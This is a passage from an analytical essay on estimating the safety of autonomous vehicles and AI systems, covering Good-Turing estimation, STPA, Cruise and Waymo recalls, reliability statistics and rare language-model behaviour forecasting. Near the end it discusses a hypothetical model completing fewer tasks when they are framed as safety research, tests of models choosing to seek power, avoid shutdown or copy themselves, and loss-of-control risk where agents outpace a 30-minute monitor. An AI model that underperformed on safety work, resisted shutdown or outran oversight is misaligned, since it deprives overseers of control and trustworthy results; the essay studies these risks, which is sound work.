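These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Pal and colleagues present the method as Good-Turing estimation, but they calculated their results using each type's share of the sample as its probability, which gives every unseen type a probability of zero. The sensor data also came from two people and were cut into five-second windows that overlapped by half, so the observations were far from independent.

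A count of types also ignores severity, so someone in a carnival costume and someone lying in the road each count as one singleton. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each type by its risk, but nobody can weight a type they haven't imagined. The estimate does not cover deliberate attacks, such as stickers designed to fool the detector.

### Driving data and heavy tails

*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) applies a related method to recorded test drives. It defines classes of scenario by their features, calculates what fraction of the classes appear in the recordings, and lists the ones that don't. The list shows developers which known situations they still need to record, as empty rows in a context table would, but it can't reveal a feature they left out of the classification.

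*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) adds an imaginary new category to the known ones. It adapts the coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many random coupons someone must collect to get a complete set. A large enough dataset will contain, with a chosen confidence, every category more common than some threshold.

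That guarantee doesn't limit the total probability of the types below the threshold. A sample of 10,000 crossings has a 95% chance of including any given type that makes up at least 1 in 3,300 crossings. Suppose there are also 1,000 types that each make up 1 in 500,000. Together they account for 0.002 of all crossings. About 20 of them will appear in the sample, nearly all once, and the other 980 will not. The Good-Turing estimate of the unseen types' total probability would be about right, but it wouldn't identify any of them.

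Philip Koopman (2018), who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, uses a similar contrast to argue that there is a limit to what testing can achieve. The table shows two hypothetical cars that each drive a billion miles in testing and meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
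| Kinds seen in testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after engineers fix every kind seen | Far longer, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

Much of the second car's risk comes from a heavy tail, a great many kinds of event that are each very rare, so fixing the failures that occur hardly makes it safer. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that such cars must recognise when they face something new and stay safe anyway. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough unknown hazardous scenarios to be confident of safety might cost too much.

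Heavy tails hinder repair more than measurement. Both cars would meet about 1,000 surprises in testing, enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 6%. Testers could also distinguish the cars by counting the kinds of surprise seen only once, since the first car would probably have none and the second about 990. This counts against Leveson's advice to fix flaws instead of measuring them, because for the second car the measurement is accurate and the fixes achieve almost nothing. But the measurement requires a billion miles of driving, during which neither the car nor the roads can change much.

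Koopman's slides have a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". A company could test whether the tail is heavy by counting how many of its fleet's surprises had happened only once. In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman expects the tail to be heavy, partly because ordinary things can occur in new combinations. A pedestrian may rest a hand on a fixed stop sign, or a road worker may hold a stop sign on a loose pole. A list of objects would treat the two scenes as the same type, because both contain a person, a pole and a sign, but a car facing the worker has to wait until the sign turns to "slow".

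### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. The recall notice, listed under *Cruise Llc*, covers 950 vehicles whose collision-detection software could wrongly make them pull over after a crash. Cruise updated its supervised test cars and said it would repair the driverless ones before they returned to service.

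An overall success rate would probably not have exposed this flaw. Pulling over is usually right after a minor collision, so the software could score well while making a dangerous choice whenever somebody was under the car. If somebody was under the car in one collision in 1,000, Cruise would have needed records of about 3,000 collisions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

STPA had a better chance of listing this context. One obvious hazard is that the car moves while touching a person, and an analyst following Thomas's procedure would derive from it a variable for where the person is. The train table includes the doorway for the same reason. The right values for the variable look obvious in hindsight, but an analyst who allowed only "ahead" and "not ahead" would have classed a person under the car as "not ahead" and marked pulling over as safe.

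### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis drove past buses that were doing so. Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* reports six cases in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19. Five of those happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

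The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November and no collisions. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

The incidents continued. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining one that happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, along with similar cases, and has not yet determined the probable cause. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted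 Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March, and notes that the query is not a finding against the company.

Waymo's low overall crash rate could not have revealed the flaw, because the school bus passes in the recall report caused no collisions. Miles driven before the summer could not have revealed it either, because the recall covers software released from 20 August 2025 onwards, only a month before the first Atlanta case (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*).

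A rate for this one context could have revealed the problem, but someone would have had to count how many stopped buses the taxis met and how many they passed. The fix is also hard to judge without the number of buses. If there were 40 incidents in the three months before the fix and 60 in the nine months after, most incidents would have followed it even though the monthly rate had halved.

An analyst using STPA would almost certainly have listed this context. Waymo had evidently considered it already, since the release that contained the fix also included other improvements for stopped school buses. Tech Brew (2026) describes trouble with school buses as too common to count as an edge case. The taxis slowed or stopped at first and then drove on, which is STPA's fourth type of unsafe control action, braking that ends too soon. In the shuttle formula, this is a problem with $e_c$ or $u_c$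 in a listed context, not with $s_0$. The NTSB has not determined the cause, so it isn't clear whether a learned component was responsible.

Koopman would still call it an edge case, because that essay defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. Koopman also takes any mistake by a self-driving car as proof that the car has met an edge case, unless equipment is defective. That link is true by definition, so it can't help anyone predict the next mistake.

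The essay more usefully points out that retraining may not work, citing a March 2026 *Wired* article about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. This case counts against the usefulness claim, because Waymo identified a flaw and tried to remove it, as Leveson recommends, but only the number of later incidents could show whether it had worked.

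Two later recalls also concern situations that any driver could have named. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that in April encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, concerns driving at speed through freeway construction zones. Poor performance in familiar contexts may matter more than contexts nobody has imagined. But companies can recall vehicles only for problems somebody has noticed, so recalls are a biased sample.

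### A context in the wording of a task

For a language model, the context can include the purpose the prompt gives for a task. For example, a model might complete 20% of a set of coding tasks when the prompt describes them as AI capabilities research, but only 12% when it describes the same tasks as safety research.

If testers used each framing for half the tasks, the overall completion rate would be 16%, the same as for a model that completed 16% under both framings. If they used only the capabilities framing, the rate would be 20%. Good-Turing estimation would not help if testers sorted the tasks by programming language and difficulty, because every type could appear hundreds of times without anyone recording the framing.

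Testers could measure the framing's influence only after someone suspected that it mattered, which fits Leveson's emphasis on looking for causes. But they would need to compare two completion rates to confirm the suspicion, so a case like this wouldn't be a reason to avoid rates.

### Whether STPA's own lists are complete

Critics of the no-probability position can reply that STPA doesn't list every context either. Its four types of unsafe control action may be provably complete, but the choice of variables still depends on what the analysts know. Thomas makes much the same complaint about fault trees. Analysts build fault trees from their own mental models of a system, so nobody can check that they have found every cause.

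*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Only two modelled the development process as well as the system in operation. The other 29 left out the stage at which a team decides which images to collect, and therefore which contexts the component never learns about. The survey proposes adding control loops for data collection, training and testing. Qi and colleagues tried this on an automatic emergency brake that other researchers had already analysed, and their model included parts of the process that the earlier model had left out.

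Yang and colleagues defend STPA's completeness. They argue that analysts who start with a list of driving scenarios can never finish it, but that completeness is "no longer theoretically impossible" if analysts treat scenarios as the result of interactions between the car and its surroundings. However, their list of unsafe control actions for a motorway pilot includes failing to steer or brake "during unplanned situations while driving", which covers every unknown context without identifying any. They also leave the detailed model of the driving environment to a later paper.

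The better defence is that STPA doesn't need to list every context, because a safety constraint can cover contexts nobody listed. If the shuttle must never drive into a solid object, that constraint applies to a person behind a sheet of board even if no analyst thought of boards. Bowers and Thomas took this approach when they analysed the safeguards around the XQ-58A's neural network.

This answers the criticism where a simple safeguard can enforce the constraint, as a laser scanner might for solid objects. It works less well for school buses, because the safeguard would also have to recognise a bus with its stop arm out, and could make mistakes in some contexts too. A laser scanner might also fail to detect a flooded road as a solid object. Analysts can write a constraint that covers every context, but they still need evidence that the safeguard enforces it.

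Thomas has another argument against using a probability to fill the gap. If engineers could say how likely a requirement was to be flawed, any figure other than 0% or 100% would only mean that they did not yet know and should find out. This is persuasive for a single requirement that engineers can examine and correct, but less so for the shuttle's unseen contexts, because some will always remain and the operator has to decide how much searching is enough.

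Thomas also criticises fault trees for lacking a stopping rule, a way to tell when an analysis is detailed enough. The context tables have no such rule for adding variables, but the Good-Turing estimate could supply part of one. If a fifth of the crossings in the trial belonged to types that appeared only once, the analysts would clearly have more contexts to list. If only 1 in 10,000 did, they would probably learn more by studying the errors in contexts they had already listed.

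## Whether exposure in deployment can be known

The shuttle detector's measured error rate of 0.000195 is an average over a test set in which 95% of the pedestrians crossed by day and 5% by night. Suppose the operator then starts a winter commuter service, on which 60% of crossings happen by day and 40% by night. The detector still misses 1 person in 10,000 by day and 1 in 500 by night, but its average error rate becomes

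$$0.6 \times 0.0001 + 0.4 \times 0.002 = 0.00086$$

This is more than four times the measured rate, although the rate in each context is the same as before. With 20 crossings an hour and one miss in ten becoming an unsafe control action, the shuttle would have a hazardous event about every 580 hours instead of every 2,600. A monitor for unfamiliar images would not flag these, because the test set contained many like them.

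Exposure also includes the number of demands, which might triple if a school opened beside the route. Once the shuttle is running, both parts of exposure are far easier to measure than errors. A shuttle that runs 70 hours a week records about 1,400 crossings, enough to estimate the hourly number to within about 5%, and its clock shows how many happened after dark. In the same week, the detector would miss only about one person. But before launch, the operator has to predict the crossings from surveys and a timetable that may change.

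### Reporting a rate for each context

Developers can avoid the averaging problem by reporting the day and night rates separately, so that operators can combine them in whatever proportions apply. If nobody knows the proportions, the higher rate, here 0.002, is an upper limit for any mix. But this limit is ten times the measured average, and relying on it might rule out a service that runs almost entirely by day.

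Measuring separate rates also takes more data. If 5% of the 50,000 pedestrians in a test appear at night, the test includes only 2,500 night-time pedestrians and about five misses among them. Five misses are compatible with a night rate from about 0.00065 to 0.0047. To collect 100 night-time misses, the testers would need a million pedestrians in the original mix, or 50,000 if they filmed only at night.

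The amount of testing needed grows with the number of contexts. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate in one context is below 1 in 10,000, testers need 30,000 pedestrians in that context without a miss. For 20 contexts, they need 600,000, and the 95% confidence still applies to each limit separately. To be 95% confident that all 20 limits hold together, they would need about 1.2 million.

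### Limits for a mix that differs from the test

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that statistical testing of software normally requires the mix of test cases to match the mix encountered in use. For existing tests that do not match, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes modelling how often each class of conditions occurs in use and reweighting the test results accordingly.

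For the commuter service, each night-time miss would count eight times and each daytime miss about 0.63 times. The reweighted estimate is correct on average, but it depends heavily on those five night-time misses. Its standard error is about 0.00036, compared with 0.00013 for a test of the same size with the service's mix of day and night. Reweighting would need more than seven times as much data to match that precision.

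Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, look for a cautious limit when the two mixes differ. The reasoning behind the rule of three gives a limit of this kind. Suppose a detector passes $n_c$ tests in each context $c$ without an error. If its error probabilities are $e_c$, the chance of this clean record is about $e^{-\sum n_c e_c}$, which is at least 5% as long as $\sum n_c e_c$ is no more than 3. The average error rate in service is $\sum s_c e_c$, where $s_c$ is each context's share of demands. It is highest if all the errors are in the context with the fewest tests relative to its share, so the limit is

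$$3 \times \max_c \frac{s_c}{n_c}$$

Suppose a better detector passes a test on 28,500 pedestrians by day and 1,500 by night. In the test mix, the limit is 3/30,000, or 0.0001. On the commuter service, it is 3 × 0.4/1,500, or 0.0008. If the testers had instead used 15,000 pedestrians in each context, the limit would be 0.0002 for any mix of day and night. That is twice the limit for the original test mix, but the testers would not have to predict the timetable.

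Testers can also update the estimate as the mix changes. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) combines monitoring of the operational profile with further testing. For each context with $t$ clean tests, it multiplies the context's share by $1/(t+2)$, the formula BMW's engineers use for a sensor with no misses. The better detector's estimated average is then 0.000067 in the test mix and 0.00029 on the commuter service. To bring the commuter estimate down to 0.000067, the developers would have to test the detector on about 7,300 more night-time pedestrians without a miss. The method works only for contexts that the operator can recognise and count, such as darkness.

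### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. A Bayesian calculation can use this knowledge, but it normally requires a full prior distribution, which specifies how likely each possible failure probability is. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements that experts can defend, then uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

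Suppose engineers are 90% sure before testing that a detector's miss probability is at most 0.0001, and want to show that it is at most 0.0002. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the probability is exactly 0.0001 and a 10% chance that it is just above 0.0002. After $n$ demands without a miss, their confidence that it is at most 0.0002 is at least

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-0.0001)^n}{0.9\,(1-0.0001)^n + 0.1\,(1-0.0002)^n}$$

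With 10,000 demands, the confidence is 96%. The rule of three would require 15,000 demands for 95% confidence. But if the engineers had been only 50% sure at the start, they would need about 29,000. The benefit therefore depends on evidence for their initial 90% confidence, and Leveson's complaint that engineers invent such figures applies. Evidence about the design is especially scarce for a learned detector.

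The amount of testing required can still be practical. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the assessment of the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant used a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. A classical test needs between 10,000 and 100,000 demands to support that target with 99% confidence. The paper also gives a method for checking how much the confidence depends on assuming that the tests are independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calculates that the same target requires 46,861, 49,322 or 51,882 failure-free demands, depending on the prior assumptions.

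None of this removes the need to know the mix of contexts.

### Starting again after a software change

When software is changed, assessors must decide how much of the evidence from the old version still counts. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments* cites Littlewood and Wright's 1997 argument about software that fails in testing and is then fixed. They argued that it is more cautious to keep the record of both the failure and the earlier successes, and assume the fix changed nothing, than to discard the record and start again.

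In the classical calculation, whether starting again after a failure takes more demands than keeping the record depends on when the failure happened. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, a fresh start needs 30,000 clean demands, while a record with one failure needs about 47,400 demands in total. Keeping the record therefore takes about another 46,400 demands if the failure came on demand 1,000, but only about another 18,400 if it came on demand 29,000, which is fewer than a fresh start needs.

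Both procedures assume that the fix didn't make the software worse in ways the evidence doesn't show. *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability* treats this assumption as a claim that needs support, and derives limits for a new system when evidence suggests that it is at least as reliable as an old one. In a simple version, if engineers are 95% confident in a limit for the old system and 90% confident that the new one is no worse, they can be at least 85% confident that the new one meets the limit. For a retrained detector, they would need to compare the two versions in every context, since retraining can improve performance by day and worsen it at night.

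### From mileage arithmetic to Waymo's record

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

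The arithmetic is still right, but fleets have become much larger. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that at that pace it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company still doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison, but less severe crashes are common enough to compare.

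| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The first row depends on only about three Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The reduction is still at least about 85% after allowing for chance in the Waymo count.

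Waymo takes its human benchmarks from police records and mileage data for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It doesn't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison has the same problem as the shuttle's mix of day and night driving.

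Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently checked the record in *Rise of the machines*. They read the narratives of crashes that companies had reported to the federal government and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same cities. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, where they counted only two crashes.

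### How the human benchmark depends on location

The table compares IIHS's and Waymo's calculations of injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. It shows how much the rate depends on which human-driven miles are chosen.

| City | IIHS | Waymo's benchmark | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.5 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.3 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 5.3 |

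Waymo's correction for unreported crashes multiplies a rate by about 1.5, enough to account for the difference between Waymo's and IIHS's estimates in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Most of the remaining difference in San Francisco probably arises because IIHS used the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. The studies also cover different years.

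Waymo's injury rate varies much less, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The choice of human miles for comparison therefore heavily affects the size of the improvement, but not the conclusion that Waymo has fewer injury crashes. Even against IIHS's lower human rates, with no correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's published injury rates are about half the human rate in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

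Insurance claims avoid the problem of crashes that nobody reported to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with newer cars that have driver-assistance features.

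Some exposure data are missing. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Without knowing how many miles each group drove in the dark, nobody can tell whether Waymo's cars do worse at night or drive more then. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so researchers can't calculate their crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is no common standard for comparing safety claims because the data are inconsistent.

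*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the kinds of crashes that happen, so it doesn't need mileage. Among reasonably severe crashes from 2021 to 2024, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles injured somebody, compared with 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless vehicles with people inside, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and those deployments are 95% below the benchmark. Empty cars therefore can't explain most of Waymo's advantage.

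Jang also cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which matched crashes by their circumstances. Automated vehicles had lower odds of an accident in most circumstances, but 5.25 times the odds at dawn or dusk. The study mixed driverless cars with cars that only assist a driver, so the figure doesn't describe Waymo, but it shows why researchers want accident rates broken down by lighting.

Which human drivers to compare against is also in dispute. A report from Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has more crashes involving serious injury or death than New York's existing for-hire vehicles. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says this is wrong. On Waymo's count of about three such crashes, the for-hire rate would have to be below about 0.23 per 100 million miles for the difference to be statistically significant. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate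 for American drivers at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles for fatal crashes alone. The claim is therefore hard to believe unless the report counted serious crashes differently.

### New cities, freeways and floods

The overall reduction in injury crashes has stayed at 82% as the service has grown. Waymo reported that figure after about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported it again after 220 million, when it added Atlanta to the analysis. It was unchanged after 271.3 million. More than a third of those miles came after the first report, so if the method stayed the same, the reduction over those later miles must also have been close to 82%.

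The evidence from a new city is much weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the 8.6 million miles that Waymo drove there. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have had no such crashes about 15% of the time.

The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven few miles. On 11 and 19 April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, according to the NHTSA recall report. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software, and began resuming freeway service on 25 June. The return to Bay Area freeways took longer. At the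 end of July, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that it was days away.

Twelve of these 13 events happened on two days. Cars with the same software that meet the same roadworks are likely to make the same mistake, so their trips aren't independent trials. A million miles driven by a large fleet in one day may reveal less about rare conditions than a million miles driven over a year.

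Flooding shows how hard it can be to enforce a condition. In the April incident, the car detected water that might be too deep, but it slowed down instead of stopping. The same day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, as the middle position recommends. But this restriction worked only where Waymo could predict a flood. During storms on 20 May, another empty car drove onto a flooded road, and Waymo temporarily stopped service in five cities, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

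Waymo opened to everyone in Dallas and Houston in August 2026, and announced in July that it would soon begin driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Denver gets appreciable snow, unlike any of the cities in Waymo's crash comparison. The existing crash rates might predict Waymo's performance on dry streets in San Diego fairly well, but they give no direct evidence about its performance in snow.

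Measuring a rate after deployment is different from predicting it beforehand. Waymo describes its crash record as a check on past performance and uses a separate safety case to decide whether to release new software. The crash record strongly contradicts the estimation claim for the roads and period it covers, because the rates include errors, recoveries and unlisted contexts in the proportions in which they occurred. But the record pools many software versions, and it can't be used to predict how a new version will behave in a new city. Teoh and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to future locations. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says current data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

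### Rare outputs from language models

Waymo can choose the cities, roads and weather its cars drive in, but the developer of a general-purpose language model usually can't choose what people ask it. Deployed models can also receive billions of queries a day. If one query in a million led to a dangerous answer, a billion queries would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers, but a test on 1,000 queries would almost certainly find none.

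Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare behaviours from small tests. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has some chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, called its elicitation probability. A query that gets a safe answer in a test might still get a dangerous one on 1 attempt in 10,000. Testers can estimate this probability by repeating the query, or calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model.

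Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues use a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, to argue that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. They estimate the constants from the ten highest-scoring queries in the test, then calculate $Q(n)$ for a much larger number of queries.

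Suppose the level is $10^{-6}$ for one query in 100 and $10^{-4}$ for one in 1,000. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two-thirds. The forecast is then about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.002, for one query in 10,000, and about 0.017 for one in 100,000. A test on 1,000 queries could therefore give warning of a query that produces the behaviour about once in every 60 attempts.

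In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for up to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least one bad output. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a log-normal curve to all the test queries instead of focusing on the highest ones.

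| Forecast | Error of the new method | Error of the log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The new method is clearly better, but its average error is still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of several thousand. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so many of these errors concerned tiny probabilities. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

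The forecasting method did better on questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Jones and colleagues gave the model instructions that assigned it different jobs and personalities, then asked it to choose between two actions. The forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad action were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the other method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

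All these experiments drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, and deployment was at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage, but note that attackers adapt and that people find new uses as models improve. The method also assumes that the rarest queries follow the same trend as the ten test queries most likely to trigger the behaviour. If one query in 100,000 contained a phrase that always triggered it, a sample of 1,000 would probably not reveal this. The results weaken the estimation claim for a known behaviour under stable use, but they don't show how to estimate risk when exposure is unknown.

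### Loss of control inside an AI company

Some hazards don't consist of a single bad output. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents that write code and do research inside the company that built them. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes an agent makes in time to prevent serious harm.

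An analyst would quantify such a risk by dividing the route to harm into steps, giving each step a probability and combining the probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues write that for loss of control "every stage of this pipeline breaks down". Analysts have no established way to divide the route into steps, no catastrophic cases from which to estimate a frequency, and no mature tests of how inclined models are to cause a catastrophe. Carlucci and colleagues accept that others have used the same approach for cyberattacks, where analysts have an agreed list of attack steps and decades of evidence. Their argument supports the estimation claim for this hazard at present, but not the existence claim.

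The absence of past cases provides very little information. Suppose ten companies had each used such agents for two years without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the chance of a catastrophe could still be as high as 15% per company per year, even if the agents and safeguards had stayed the same throughout.

Carlucci and colleagues therefore apply STPA and two related methods to a hypothetical company reconstructed from public documents. They find about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in the published controls. For example, the documents name somebody who can expand an agent's deployment, but nobody who can reduce it. They find these problems without estimating a probability, as the usefulness claim would predict. But they acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly draw the control structure differently. The findings also don't show which gap is most likely to matter.

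Exposure should be easier to measure here than for a public chatbot, because the company chooses the agents' tasks and can log their actions. One gap that Carlucci and colleagues identify is that a 30-minute monitoring delay may be too long for the speed at which agents act. An agent that changed the code every 20 seconds would make 90 changes before the monitor reported the first one. The company could count these changes in its logs, and it would need that count to decide how short the delay has to be.
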